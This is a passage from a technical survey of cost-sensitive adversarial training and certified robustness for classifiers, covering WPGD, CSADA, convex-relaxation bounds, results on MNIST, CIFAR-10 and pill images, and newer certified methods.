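which is the label's row of costs times the predicted probabilities. With $p=1$ this is the expected cost that Galdran and colleagues added to their training loss. The transport theory explains where the formula comes from, but the algorithm never has to solve a transport problem. It takes about as much computation as ordinary PGD training.

Each training step then has two parts:

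1. Run PGD to find the perturbed image $x^*$ within the budget that makes $W$ as large as possible. (The full objective also subtracts a multiple of the prediction's entropy, which favours perturbations that produce confident predictions.)
2. Update the network to reduce the ordinary cross-entropy, $-\log p_y(x^*)$, on that image.

In the ransomware example, step 1 picks $\delta = -1$, where the expected cost is 6.2. Step 2 then trains the network to recognise the file that had passed as legitimate. An attack that starts from the original file also moves towards $\delta = -1$ from its first step.

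However, the attack does not always push hardest towards the costliest class. The exponent $p$ controls how much a class's cost matters relative to its probability. As with the expected cost in the training loss, the gradient of $W$ with respect to the logit of class $k$ is $p_k$ times the difference between $C(y,k)^p$ and the current value of $W$. If $p$ is low and the network classifies the image confidently, $W$ is small compared with the costs, and the attack pushes towards each wrong class roughly in proportion to $C(y,k)^p\,p_k$. For example, if the network gives a ransomware file a probability of 0.01 for adware and 0.001 for "legitimate", then with $p=1$ the attack pushes four times as hard towards adware, because adware is ten times as probable and "legitimate" is only 2.5 times as costly. With $p=2.5$ the two pushes are about equal. With $p=10$ the cost of "legitimate" raises $W$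 to about 10 million, which exceeds adware's cost of about 1 million, so the attack pushes towards "legitimate" and slightly away from adware.

Apart from its effect through the entropy term, multiplying a whole row of the cost matrix by 100 doesn't change which perturbation is worst. Because WPGD also leaves the outer loss unchanged, the training stays the same. WPGD can rank the wrong answers for a ransomware file, but making ransomware matter more than adware would also take a class weight in the outer loss. If all wrong answers for a class cost the same, maximising $W$ amounts to minimising $p_y$, as in an ordinary untargeted attack. If they all cost nothing, as for legitimate files in the earlier matrix, the attack has no cost to increase and the network trains on nearly clean files.

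Terzi and colleagues define the cost matrix as symmetric, but the algorithm doesn't require symmetry because the attack uses only the row of the true class. A defender could assign a high cost to classifying ransomware as legitimate and no cost to the reverse.

An alternative to maximising the expected cost is to maximise the lowest expected cost among the classifier's possible predictions. Hartnett and colleagues designed this attack for a classifier that predicts the class with the lowest expected cost instead of the most probable class. The attack leaves the classifier uncertain between several classes rather than confidently wrong. In their three-class illustration, the expected cost at that point is 2.4, while a targeted attack that reached the worst confusion would incur a cost of 10. They concluded that a targeted attack should do more damage if both attacks work as well as they can,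 which also makes it the better model for the training attack.

### WordNet costs and the exponent

Terzi and colleagues use costs based on WordNet to direct the training attack towards dissimilar classes, such as trucks for an image of a cat. The resulting networks resist those confusions but are largely undefended against confusions between cats and dogs.

Lower values of the weighted score $S$ are better. On CIFAR-10, with an attack budget of 4 of the 255 brightness steps, the smaller network scored −0.14 with ordinary PGD training, −0.26 with exponent $p=1$, −0.34 with $p=2.5$ and −0.53 with $p=10$, though $p=10$ also produced clearly more errors overall. A score of zero corresponds to a larger network with ordinary PGD training, so the −0.14 is not an effect of the costs.

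With $p=1$, the costs sometimes had hardly any effect. On Tiny ImageNet, the larger network scored −9.48 with $p=0$, which treats all wrong classes alike, and −9.62 with $p=1$. This fits the calculation above, in which a modest difference in cost could not outweigh a tenfold difference in probability.

The control over individual pairs is also imprecise. The WordNet costs should protect the boundary between birds and airplanes, but the CIFAR-10 network trained with $p=2.5$ was less robust at that boundary than the one trained with ordinary PGD. Terzi and colleagues welcome this because birds and airplanes look alike, but it would be a failure for a defender who had deliberately set a high cost for that pair.

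WPGD flattens boundaries where the cost is high and preserves them where it is low, because a high cost directs the attack to a boundary and training against the attack flattens it. The paper's main text describes this correctly, but one caption reverses it, which could mislead anyone who sets the costs by hand.

### The argument from overfitting

Chen, Al Kontar and colleagues (2022), in *Rethinking Cost-sensitive Classification in Deep Learning via Adversarial Data Augmentation*, arrived at targeted training attacks from a different problem. They wanted a classifier that checks photographs of pills against a prescription, where confusing two makers' versions of an acid reflux tablet is harmless but giving a patient the blood sugar drug glipizide instead of the sleeping medicine trazodone can cause brain damage. Nobody attacks this classifier. Their reason for perturbing the training images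 anyway is an argument that costs in the loss cannot influence a large network:

1. A large enough network can fit its training set perfectly, giving every training image a probability of nearly 1 for the right class.
2. At that point the probability of every wrong class is nearly 0, so the expected cost on the training set is nearly 0 too, whatever the cost matrix contains.
3. A network that minimises the ordinary loss therefore also minimises the cost-sensitive one, and training has no reason to prefer a network that avoids the costly mistakes.
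4. Networks that fit the training set equally well can still make different mistakes on new images, and these are the mistakes that matter.

Chen and colleagues tested this on all 90 class pairs of MNIST and again on those of CIFAR-10. They first trained ResNet-34, a residual network with 34 layers, until its training loss was below 0.001. For each pair $(j,k)$ they then trained the network for ten more epochs on a loss that counted nothing except that confusion:

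$$-\log(1-p_k) \quad \text{for images of class } j, \text{ and 0 for all other images}$$

A network could minimise this loss by never predicting $k$. Even with such a one-sided objective, the error rates for the chosen pairs did not improve.

The design of the test nearly guaranteed this result. The gradient of $-\log(1-p_k)$ with respect to the logit of class $k$ is $p_k$, so once the network gives class $k$ a probability of 0.0001 on the training images, ten epochs at a low learning rate will barely change the network. The experiment shows that adding costs after the network has fitted its data is too late, but it doesn't test whether costs would help if they were included from the start.

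In *What is the Effect of Importance Weighting in Deep Learning?*, Byrd and Lipton (2018) trained networks from scratch to tell cats from dogs, with class weights ranging from 256:1 in favour of one class to 256:1 in favour of the other. The class weights strongly affected predictions early in training, but the effect had mostly disappeared after 1,000 epochs. By then, networks trained with very different class weights agreed on about as many test images as networks that differed only in their random starting values.

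Theory explains this in the simplest case. If a straight boundary can separate two classes, gradient descent on cross-entropy slowly moves the classifier's boundary towards the one with the widest margin. That boundary depends on where the training points lie, not on their weights in the loss. *Understanding the role of importance weighting for deep learning* (2021) confirms that weights can speed up the approach to this boundary without changing it, but do change the solution on any part of the data that the classifier can't separate.

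The argument has exceptions. Byrd and Lipton found that the weights regained some of their effect with an L2 penalty, which keeps the network's parameters small, or with batch normalisation, which rescales values inside the network. *Is Importance Weighting Incompatible with Interpolating Classifiers?* (2021) proves for linear classifiers that weights keep their influence after a perfect fit if the loss shrinks polynomially as an example gets safer, instead of exponentially as cross-entropy does. Step 3 therefore holds when the loss shrinks exponentially and training is long with little regularisation.

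### Does the argument hold under attack?

Adversarial training computes the loss on attacked images, which are much harder to fit than clean ones. When the network still misclassifies some of them, there are errors for the costs to weight.

A network can still fit its training set almost perfectly under attack. In *Adversarially Robust Generalization Requires More Data* (2018), Schmidt, Santurkar and colleagues trained a wide residual network on CIFAR-10. Under PGD, it correctly classified practically the whole training set but only 47% of the test set. The fit also depends on the network's size. In *Towards the Memorization Effect of Neural Networks in Adversarial Training* (2021), a wide network reached about 100% accuracy under attack on the most unusual CIFAR-100 training images, while a smaller ResNet-18 reached about 80%.

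Practitioners have good reason to stop before that point. Rice, Wong and Kolter (2020), in *Overfitting in adversarially robust deep learning*, found that the loss on attacked training images keeps falling long after robustness on new images starts to decline. On CIFAR-10, their network's robust test error reached a low of 43.2% soon after the first cut in the learning rate, then rose back to 51.4% by the end of training. Stopping early improved robustness as much as nearly all the more elaborate methods published by then. Wei, Guo and Wang (2025), in *Identifying and Understanding Cross-Class Features in Adversarial Training*, report the same pattern and find it milder at a budget of 2/255 than at 8/255. When training stops at the network's most robust point, the network still makes errors on attacked training images.

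Very large training sets have a similar effect. Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, trained networks on up to 300 million synthetic images in the style of CIFAR-10. The runs behind their scaling laws used nearly every image only once, so the networks had little chance to memorise any. Their best network reached 74% accuracy under AutoAttack, so errors under attack should be common on its training images too.

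The argument from overfitting is therefore much weaker for adversarial training as people usually practise it. Reweighting classes also raised worst-class robust accuracy in the results in the previous section, which could not have happened if the weights had no effect.

Aiming the attack may still help, but for a different reason. If the true worst perturbation of an image leaves the prediction correct, no allowed perturbation can produce a wrong class. But PGD only approximates the worst perturbation, so a network can look safe on every training image because the attack was never aimed at the costly class. Before the network looks safe, the attack may keep finding the easy mistakes while the costly ones get little training, as in the ransomware example.

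### CSADA's targeted attack

Chen and colleagues call their method cost-sensitive adversarial data augmentation (CSADA). It adds perturbed copies of the training images, one for each wrong class, and weights them by cost:

$$\min_\theta \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\left[L(\theta,x_i,y_i) + \lambda\sum_{k}\tilde{C}(y_i,k)\,L\big(\theta,\,x_i+\delta_i^{(k)},\,y_i\big)\right]$$

The perturbation $\delta_i^{(k)}$ maximizes the probability of class $k$ within the budget, and $\lambda$ sets how much the perturbed copies count. The weights $\tilde{C}$ are the costs raised to a power $\tau$ and divided by their total, so with $\tau = 3$, a cost of 10 counts a thousand times as much as a cost of 1.

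WPGD uses the costs to direct the attack and leaves the loss unchanged, whereas CSADA aims each attack at its assigned class and uses the costs to weight the result in the loss. CSADA can therefore give mistakes on ransomware more weight than mistakes on adware. When a row of the cost matrix has only one costly target, both attacks maximise the probability of that target.

CSADA's search has unusual stopping rules. For an image of class $y$ and a target $k$, it runs as follows:

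1. If the network already misclassifies the image, leave the image unchanged.
2. Otherwise take a small step that raises the probability of $k$, and pull the result back within the budget.
3. If the network now predicts $k$, stop and keep this version.
4. If it now predicts some third class, reject the step and keep the version before it.
5. If it still predicts $y$, go back to step 2, up to a fixed number of steps.

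The attack is meant to produce a training image close to the boundary between $y$ and $k$, because training on it as a $y$ pushes the boundary towards $k$. In a demonstration with three clouds of points in the plane and one costly pair, a network that had fitted all its training points still made several costly errors on new ones. After training with CSADA, it made no costly errors, and the other boundaries had hardly moved.

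These rules are less suitable for defending against attackers. In the ransomware example, the attack on "legitimate" would stop just past $\delta = -0.75$, where the prediction changes, although an attacker can go on to −1. Step 4 also causes a problem when the only route from one class to another leads through a third. If a cat can only be changed into a truck by passing through "dog", the search stops at the edge of "dog" and the network never trains on an image that passes for a truck.

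Attacking every image once for each wrong class would be slow, so the practical version of CSADA draws one ordered pair of classes $(j,k)$ for each batch, with probability $\tilde{C}(j,k)$, and attacks only the images of class $j$ in that batch. Higher-cost pairs are therefore drawn more often. With ten equally common classes, about a tenth of the images are attacked. Chen and colleagues describe the result as an unbiased estimate of the full objective, but their formula also adds the $\lambda$-weighted loss of the images that were not attacked, so it gives clean images more weight than the full objective does. This should matter little for a network that already fits its clean images.

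### Two classes and three

With only two classes, CSADA turns out to be a familiar method. The two probabilities add up to 1, so the perturbation that most raises the probability of the wrong class is also the one that most lowers the probability of the right class, and therefore the one that most increases the cross-entropy:

$$\arg\max_\delta\; p_{\text{wrong}} \;=\; \arg\max_\delta\; (1-p_y) \;=\; \arg\max_\delta\; (-\log p_y)$$

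Chen and colleagues conclude that, with only two classes, their problem is equivalent to a min-max problem with a cost on each class. For a malware detector that only separates malicious from harmless files, CSADA is class-weighted adversarial training plus the loss on clean files, because an untargeted attack already aims at the only possible mistake.

The equivalence breaks down with three classes. Their counterexample has logits of $3\delta$ for the true class, $2\delta$ for the target and $-10\delta$ for the third class. With a budget of 1, the untargeted attack goes to $\delta = -1$, where the third class wins by a wide margin. The targeted attack maximises

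$$p_{\text{target}} = \frac{1}{e^{\delta} + 1 + e^{-12\delta}}$$

which peaks at about $\delta = 0.19$, on the other side of the original input. The network gives the target a probability of 0.43 there and still predicts the true class. In fact no value of $\delta$ makes the target win outright in this example, so the targeted attack trains against a confusion that cannot happen and leaves a real one alone. If mistakes for the third class cost nothing, no harm results. If the defender has wrongly set that cost to zero, the untargeted attack would have been the better choice.

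### Results without an attacker

Chen and colleagues compared CSADA with two other ways of adding costs to a trained network. The first adds a term to the loss that penalizes the probabilities of wrong classes, weighted by cost. The second adds a layer that predicts the cost of each possible answer. The figures for CIFAR-10 and MNIST are the average cost per 100 test images, with costs drawn at random from a Pareto distribution, which produces many small values and a few very large ones. The figures for the pills are the total cost of all mistakes on the test set.

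| Test | Measure | Before | CSADA | Cost penalty | Cost-predicting layer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | Weighted error | 5.49 | 4.20 | 5.07 | 5.12 |
| | Accuracy | 95.70% | 95.54% | 95.58% | 95.53% |
| MNIST | Weighted error | 0.46 | 0.25 | 0.44 | 0.43 |
| | Accuracy | 99.67% | 99.62% | 99.66% | 99.64% |
| Pills, ResNet-34 | Total cost | 36.0 | 18.0 | 31.0 | 29.2 |
| | Accuracy | 99.61% | 99.68% | 99.53% | 99.53% |
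| Pills, ResNet-9 | Total cost | 434.0 | 345.4 | 381.2 | 413.6 |
| | Accuracy | 92.75% | 92.84% | 92.43% | 91.21% |

On CIFAR-10, CSADA made slightly more mistakes than the original network, about 446 instead of 430 in 10,000 images, but the average cost of a mistake fell from 1.28 to 0.94. The error rate on one of the three costliest pairs fell from 6.00% to 3.21%, and the error rates on the other two also fell.

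The average cost per mistake is below 1, so some costs must have been below 1, but a standard Pareto distribution with the stated parameters has no values that low. The costs may have come from software that uses a version starting at 0. More seriously, Chen and colleagues chose $\lambda = 2$ for CIFAR-10 from a graph of test results, so the improvement from 5.49 to 4.20 is probably somewhat overstated.

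The pill dataset has 13,955 photographs of 20 products. A pharmacist reviewed the original network's errors and gave four dangerous confusions a cost of 8 or 10, leaving all others at 1. CSADA halved the total cost from 36 to 18, but the reduction comes from only two photographs. The original network made 11 mistakes on the test set, three of them dangerous. In all five runs, CSADA corrected the same two dangerous mistakes but not the third. One was a trazodone tablet mistaken for glipizide (cost 10), and the other was a tablet of the heart drug amiodarone mistaken for the gout drug allopurinol (cost 8).

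The smaller ResNet-9 provides a better test because it makes many more mistakes. It also doesn't fit its training data perfectly, so ordinary cost penalties should start to work if the argument from overfitting is right. The penalty cut the total cost from 434 to 381, clearly more than the variation between runs. Both rival methods reduced the cost by a smaller percentage on this network than on ResNet-34, although Chen and colleagues say they did better on it. The penalty reduced the cost by 12% on ResNet-9 and 14% on ResNet-34, and the cost-predicting layer reduced it by 5% and 19%. ResNet-34 made too few mistakes for this comparison to settle the matter. Simply using the larger network cut the cost from 434 to 36, far more than any of the cost-sensitive methods did.

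All these figures count natural errors, the mistakes a network makes on unaltered photographs. Chen and colleagues state that their problem has no adversary once the classifier is in use. The perturbations only move boundaries during training, and their size was not meant to match any attacker's. In the CIFAR-10 runs, the limit was an $\ell_\infty$ distance of 1. If pixel values run from 0 to 1, that is the whole range from black to full brightness, so the small steps and early stopping must have been the main limits on the perturbations.

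CSADA's networks are therefore unlikely to resist a real attack on the costly pairs. They have the high clean accuracy of ordinary networks, and the CIFAR-10 networks were trained for only ten more epochs, at a learning rate of 0.0000005. A targeted PGD attack on each costly pair, at a standard budget, would show whether they can resist. Turning CSADA into a defence would probably require dropping the early stopping, letting each attack use its full budget, and training from scratch instead of adjusting a finished network.

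## Guarantees for chosen pairs by convex relaxation

Certified training replaces the attack used in training with a calculation that covers every perturbation within the budget. *Provable defenses against adversarial examples via the convex outer adversarial polytope* (Wong and Kolter, 2017) introduced a calculation that gives a separate guarantee for each wrong class, so a cost matrix fits into it directly. Zhang and Evans built their training method on this calculation.

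### Drawing a convex set around the reachable outputs

An attacker with a fixed budget can move the network's logits anywhere within a set of reachable outputs. The input is safe from class $k$ if the true class's logit is at least as high as $k$'s at every point of that set. Checking this exactly requires finding the true class's smallest lead over $k$ in the set, which is NP-hard and can take too long to be practical for large networks.

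The difficulty comes from the network's rectified linear units (ReLUs), each of which takes an input $a$ and outputs the larger of $a$ and 0. If $a$ stays positive under every allowed perturbation, the unit passes it on unchanged, and if $a$ stays negative, the unit outputs 0. The troublesome units are those whose input can have either sign. For an input that ranges from $\ell < 0$ to $u > 0$, Wong and Kolter let the output $h$ take any value that satisfies

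$$h \ge 0, \qquad h \ge a, \qquad h \le \frac{u\,(a-\ell)}{u-\ell}$$

On a graph of $h$ against $a$, these conditions enclose a triangle whose two lower sides are the true ReLU. The relaxed set of outputs is convex and contains every output an attacker can reach, as well as some that no perturbation can produce. Finding the true class's smallest lead within this larger set is a linear program, which standard methods solve efficiently.

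Suppose an attacker can change a ransomware file by an amount $\delta$ between −1 and 1, and the network has two ReLUs, $h_1 = \max(0,\delta)$ and $h_2 = \max(0,\delta-0.5)$. The ransomware logit exceeds the "legitimate" logit by $0.9 - h_1 + 2h_2$ and the adware logit by $0.6 - h_1 + 2h_2$. Both margins are smallest at $\delta = 0.5$. There, the relaxation allows $h_1$ to be as large as 0.75, although its true value is 0.5.

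| Method | Smallest lead over "legitimate" | Smallest lead over adware |
|---|---|---|
| Exact | 0.40 | 0.10 |
| Convex relaxation | 0.15 | −0.15 |
| Separate range for each unit | −0.10 | −0.40 |

The file is safe from both classes, but the relaxation proves only that it is safe from "legitimate". The relaxation can fail to certify a safe input, but it never certifies an unsafe one. The last row uses a cruder method called interval bound propagation. It combines the highest value of $h_1$ with the lowest value of $h_2$, although no single $\delta$ produces both, and it cannot prove that the file is safe from either class.

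### The bound J

Solving a linear program for every image and every wrong class would make training far too slow. Wong and Kolter instead used each program's dual problem, where any feasible solution gives a lower bound on the original minimum. They showed that a second network, built from the first one's weights and run backwards, computes such a solution in one pass. The result, $J_k(x)$, is a guaranteed lower bound on the true class's lead over class $k$. It can be somewhat lower than the linear program's minimum, though the two are equal in the ransomware example.

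If $J_k(x) \ge 0$, no perturbation within the budget can put $k$ ahead of the true class. $J$ is also differentiable, so gradient descent can raise it. Cross-entropy depends only on the true class's leads over the others, and replacing each lead with its lower bound gives Wong and Kolter's training loss:

$$\log\Big(1+\sum_{k\ne y} e^{-J_k(x)}\Big)$$

This bound is never lower than the true worst-case loss. Wong and Kolter used this method to train an MNIST network and proved that its error stays below 5.8% under any attack within an $\ell_\infty$ budget of 0.1.

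### The cost-sensitive objective

Zhang and Evans kept only the costly targets in the sum, multiplied each by its cost and added ordinary cross-entropy on the clean images:

$$\min_\theta\; \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} -\log p_{y_i}(x_i) \;+\; \alpha \sum_{j}\frac{1}{N_j}\sum_{i:\,y_i=j}\log\Big(1+\sum_{k\in\Omega_j} C(j,k)\,e^{-J_k(x_i)}\Big)$$

The index $j$ runs over the costly seed classes, $N_j$ is the number of training images in class $j$, and $\alpha$ sets the balance between clean accuracy and robustness. Images from other classes affect only the first term.

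The second term averages within each seed class and then adds the averages. A rare class therefore counts as much as a common one, which suits malware detection, where harmless files usually outnumber malicious ones. The total also grows with the number of costly seed classes. This is probably one reason the best $\alpha$ was between 4 and 10 for single pairs on MNIST but only 0.1 or 0.2 when five digits were costly seeds.

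### Costs as logit margins

A cost inside the logarithm works differently from a weight on the loss, because

$$C\,e^{-J} = e^{-(J-\ln C)}$$

A cost of $C$ has the same effect as adding $\ln C$ to the target's logit during training. A cost of 10 requires about 2.3 logits of extra lead, 100 requires 4.6, and 1,000 requires 6.9. Raising a cost from 10 to 20 adds only 0.7. A cost of 0 corresponds to adding minus infinity, which removes the target from the loss.

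With one costly target, the strength with which training pushes $J$ upwards is

$$\frac{C\,e^{-J}}{1+C\,e^{-J}}$$

| Current bound $J$ | Cost 1 | Cost 10 | Cost 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| −5 | 0.993 | 0.999 | 1.000 |
| 0 | 0.500 | 0.909 | 0.990 |
| 2 | 0.119 | 0.575 | 0.931 |
| 5 | 0.007 | 0.063 | 0.403 |

For an image that is far from safe, the cost makes almost no difference, because training already pushes about as hard as it can. The cost matters once the bound is near or above zero, where a higher cost makes training keep pushing for longer. By contrast, a class weight of 10 would multiply the push by 10 at every value of $J$. If several targets have a cost for the same image, they share the push in proportion to $C(j,k)\,e^{-J_k}$, so raising the cost of one target reduces the share that goes to the others.

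The logarithm creates a mismatch between the training loss and the robust cost. In the cheque forger's matrix, turning a 0 into a 9 costs 81 and turning it into a 1 costs 1. If $J$ is just below zero for only one of these targets, the robust cost is 81 times as large when that target is the 9, but the training loss is only about six times as large ($\ln 82$ against $\ln 2$). A defender who wants the loss to follow the robust cost could minimise the sum of $C(j,k)\ln(1+e^{-J_k})$ instead, though a few very high costs might then dominate training. With binary costs the mismatch disappears. Every image that fails has a loss of at least $\ln 2$, so the average loss divided by $\ln 2$ is an upper bound on the robust error.

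### Results on MNIST

The MNIST network had two convolutional and two fully connected layers. Zhang and Evans trained it for 60 epochs, raising the $\ell_\infty$ budget from 0.05 to 0.2 over the first 20. For each cost matrix, they tried five widely spaced values of $\alpha$ and then a finer set around the best one. Among the networks within the 4% limit on clean error, they kept the one with the lowest cost-sensitive robust error on held-out images. They compared these networks with a single one trained on Wong and Kolter's uniform loss.

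| Costly confusions | Pairs | Robust error, uniform | Robust error, cost-sensitive | Relative reduction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 taken for 2 | 1 | 0.92% | 0.31% | 66% |
| 6 taken for 5 | 1 | 3.55% | 0.42% | 88% |
| 4 taken for 9 | 1 | 10.08% | 1.02% | 90% |
| 0 taken for any other digit | 9 | 3.67% | 0.92% | 75% |
| 2 taken for any other digit | 9 | 14.34% | 3.68% | 74% |
| 8 taken for any other digit | 9 | 22.28% | 5.75% | 74% |
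| Any other digit taken for 1 | 9 | 2.23% | 0.14% | 94% |
| Any other digit taken for 5 | 9 | 3.10% | 0.29% | 91% |
| Any other digit taken for 8 | 9 | 5.24% | 0.54% | 90% |
| Ten most vulnerable pairs | 10 | 11.14% | 7.02% | 37% |
| Ten random pairs | 10 | 5.01% | 2.18% | 56% |
| Odd digits taken for any other digit | 45 | 14.45% | 9.97% | 31% |
| Even digits taken for any other digit | 45 | 13.13% | 9.44% | 28% |

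Clean error stayed between 2.49% and 3.52%, compared with 3.39% for the uniform network. Some of the percentages are based on few images. The number of images of 0 without a guarantee against being mistaken for 2 fell from nine to three, while for 4 mistaken for 9 the number fell from 99 to 10.

### Why sparse matrices gain more

Zhang and Evans expected the largest gains from sparse matrices, those with few costly pairs, because the network can then ignore most confusions. The results in the table broadly fit this, but the gain doesn't depend only on the number of pairs. Ten scattered pairs gained much less than nine pairs in one row or column.

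The last layer of the network may explain why. It adds a constant, the bias, to each logit, and this carries over unchanged into the bound. Lowering the bias of class 9 by 1 raises $J$ by exactly 1 for every other digit that might be taken for a 9, on every image. Raising the bias of class 8 by 1 does the same for every confusion in which an 8 is the seed. Changing one bias can therefore help to protect a single pair, a whole row or a whole column, but it also makes the network miss some 9s or label too many images as 8s.

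As with 4 and 9 earlier, a shift can't protect both directions of a confusion at once. The odd-digit matrix has 20 entries with this problem, all for confusions between two odd digits. To protect those, the network must learn features that separate the digits more widely. Zhang and Evans report clean error only for all classes together, so it is unclear how much of the measured gain came from simple shifts.

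### Graded costs

The forger's matrix also has 45 costly pairs, but none of them is the reverse of another. The same is true of its mirror image, in which only turning a digit into a smaller one has a cost. The third graded task used CIFAR-10, with a cost of 10 for a vehicle misclassified as an animal and 1 for a vehicle misclassified as another kind of vehicle.

| Task | Robust cost, uniform | Robust cost, cost-sensitive | Relative reduction |
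|---|---|---|---|
| Digit taken for a larger one | 2.245 | 0.947 | 58% |
| Digit taken for a smaller one | 3.344 | 1.549 | 54% |
| Vehicle taken for any other class | 4.183 | 3.095 | 26% |

The two digit tasks improved by more than half, about twice as much as the odd and even digits did with equally many pairs. This fits the explanation from one-way shifts, though robust cost and robust error are different measures. (Zhang and Evans list all 10,000 test digits as seeds in both tasks. A 9 has no larger digit to become and a 0 no smaller one, so dividing by costly seeds alone would raise the first four costs by about 11% and leave the reductions unchanged.)

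Zhang and Evans also tested two robust networks on unaltered digits, using the version of the forger's matrix with the extra charge of 0.1. Cost-sensitive robust training, meant to defend against the forger, also reduced the cost of accidental misreadings. The average cost per digit was 0.252 after uniform robust training and 0.060 after cost-sensitive robust training, close to the ordinary network's 0.054. The two robust networks had similar error rates, 3.49% and 3.38%, but the average cost per mistake was about 7.2 for the first and 1.8 for the second.

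That experiment also gives a rough idea of how much training runs vary. Its uniform network had a robust cost of 1.982, compared with 2.245 in the main experiment, even though the extra charge could only raise the cost for a given network. The two networks must therefore have differed by at least 12% on this measure. The reductions on the digit tasks are much larger, but Zhang and Evans report no repeated runs. *On the Extreme Variance of Certified Local Robustness Across Model Seeds* (2026) studies this kind of variation, where "seeds" are the random starting points of training.

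### Results on CIFAR-10

The CIFAR-10 network had four convolutional layers and two fully connected ones, and the $\ell_\infty$ budget was 2/255. The uniform network misclassified 31.80% of clean images.

| Costly confusions | Robust error, uniform | Robust error, cost-sensitive | Clean error, cost-sensitive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frog taken for bird | 19.90% | 1.20% | 27.88% |
| Cat taken for airplane | 9.30% | 2.60% | 28.63% |
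| Dog taken for any other class | 57.20% | 28.90% | 30.69% |
| Truck taken for any other class | 35.60% | 15.40% | 31.55% |
| Any other class taken for deer | 16.99% | 3.77% | 26.69% |
| Any other class taken for ship | 9.42% | 3.06% | 24.80% |
| Animal taken for vehicle | 16.67% | 7.42% | 26.65% |
| Vehicle taken for animal | 12.07% | 8.00% | 27.60% |

Robust error and clean error both fell in every task, clean error by up to seven points. Training a small network to raise every bound restricts it severely, so dropping most of the bounds lets it classify clean inputs more accurately. The uniform loss also had no clean term and no adjustable $\alpha$, which gave the cost-sensitive networks an advantage unrelated to the costs.

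For dogs, more than a quarter of the images still had no guarantee. When Zhang and Evans varied the attacker's budget for this task, and for a digit task with 9 as the seed class, the cost-sensitive network outperformed the uniform one throughout, and the gap grew with the budget.

### Small networks and small budgets

The budget of 2/255 is a quarter of the usual 8/255. Larger budgets are harder to certify, partly because more ReLUs can have inputs of either sign. Each such ReLU adds slack to the bound, and the slack accumulates from layer to layer.

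The time needed to compute $J$ also grows, in the worst case, with the square of the network's size. For CIFAR-10, Zhang and Evans trained with an approximation based on random projections, which scales better but gave slightly worse results than the exact computation on networks small enough for both. They describe their models as toys. Xin and colleagues, who later reran the method on CIFAR-10, consider it infeasible for their larger photographs and skin lesion images.

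Training also raises a network's bounds only for the class pairs with a nonzero cost in its cost matrix. Each row of cost-sensitive MNIST results in the table therefore comes from a different network, and each new cost matrix requires a new search for $\alpha$.

### Newer bounds

Uniform certified training has advanced since 2019. *Towards Stable and Efficient Training of Verifiably Robust Neural Networks* (2019) combined interval bounds, the crudest method in the ransomware example, with a tighter linear relaxation. Interval bounds can be far too pessimistic. In a two-layer example from *Understanding Certified Training with Interval Bound Propagation* (2023), the wrong class's score always stays at least 0.3 below the right one's, but the interval bound allows it to be 0.6 above. Unexpectedly, networks trained on interval bounds end up with better guarantees than networks trained on tighter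 relaxations alone. Melis, Martínez Del Rincón and Sharma (2026), in *Improving Certified Robustness via Adversarial Distillation*, cite earlier work's explanation that tighter relaxations make the loss discontinuous and harder to minimise.

Their own method, AD-CERT, combines an interval-bound loss with a term that trains the network to imitate an adversarially trained one on attacked images. A slower, more exact verifier then checks the finished network. On CIFAR-10 at 2/255, AD-CERT reaches 79.21% clean accuracy and 65.08% certified accuracy, while Zhang and Evans's uniform network had only 68.2% clean accuracy. At 8/255, its clean accuracy is 53.69% and its certified accuracy is 35.84%. A network can resist attacks well and still be hard to certify. The adversarially trained teacher for 2/255 kept 72.41% accuracy under AutoAttack, but the verifier could not certify any of the first ten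 images within its limit of 1,000 seconds.

A cost matrix would fit these newer methods just as easily. AD-CERT's interval loss has the same form as Wong and Kolter's, with one bound per wrong class, so a defender could multiply each exponential by its cost. More precise verifiers also produce bounds for single pairs. *Privacy-Preserving Robustness Verification for Neural Networks* (2026) describes the usual method, which subtracts the wrong class's weights from the true class's in the last layer and then bounds the single number that results. α,β-CROWN, which won the field's annual competition every year from 2021 to 2025, computes linear bounds that are differentiable, according to *Bridging Control with Neural Network Verifier alpha-beta-CROWN* (2026), so training can raise a chosen bound directly.

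Even so, nobody seems to have used any of these bounds to train a network for a general cost matrix. Xin and colleagues (2025) knew of only one earlier certified cost-sensitive method, Zhang and Evans's, and their own method uses randomized smoothing. *Towards Verified and Targeted Explanations through Formal Methods* (2026) verifies robustness against one chosen target class, but uses the result to explain predictions.

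### Guarantees for special kinds of cost matrix

Some certified methods handle particular patterns of costs without a full matrix. Leino and Fredrikson (2021), in *Relaxing Local Robustness*, let a defender list sets of classes that an attacker may confuse with one another. Their bound for classes $j$ and $k$ is the current lead minus the most it can shrink:

$$z_j - z_k - \epsilon K_{jk}$$

where $K_{jk}$ limits how fast the difference between the two logits can change. On satellite images, a standard certified network had the right label and a guarantee for 74.9% of images. Allowing confusions with highways and rivers, which look alike in small image patches, raised the share to 79.8%, and also allowing confusions between two kinds of cropland raised it to 81.9%. Part of the gain comes from the easier test, since a certified answer can now contain several labels. The sets also work in both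 directions, so they can't protect malware from being taken for a harmless file while permitting the reverse.

Pfrommer, Anderson and colleagues (2023), in *Asymmetric Certified Robustness via Feature-Convex Neural Networks*, protect exactly that one direction in problems with two classes. Their network computes a score $g$ that is a convex function of the input's features, and labels a file malicious if the score is positive. A convex function never drops below its tangent, so the slope at one point limits how fast the score can fall in any direction. The certified radius is

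$$\frac{g}{\text{Lip}\cdot\|\nabla g\|_*}$$

where $\text{Lip}$ limits how fast the features change with the input, and the dual norm $\|\cdot\|_*$ is the sum of absolute values for an $\ell_\infty$ attacker. With a score of 2, a slope of 40 and a $\text{Lip}$ of 1, no attacker can hide the file by changing every value by less than 0.05. The formula needs no relaxation, and it gives no guarantee for harmless files. Lowering the threshold for "malicious" enlarges every radius but causes more false alarms. Pfrommer and colleagues therefore compare methods at the threshold where both classes have the same clean accuracy.

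A limit on the size of a perturbation doesn't describe well what malware authors do, since they have to keep the file working. *On Training Robust PDF Malware Classifiers* (2019) instead defines the attacker's options as edits to the document. One robustness property requires the classifier to keep labeling a malicious PDF as malicious no matter how many pages from harmless documents an attacker inserts. Training for such properties also made the classifiers harder to evade for attackers who could make other edits.

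## Guarantees for chosen pairs by randomized smoothing

Convex relaxation follows a perturbation through every layer of a network, so it is limited to small networks and small perturbations. Randomized smoothing needs no access to the layers. It classifies many noisy copies of an input, takes the majority vote, and uses the vote shares to prove how far an attacker would have to move the input to change the result. Xin and colleagues adapted randomized smoothing to cost matrices in 2025.

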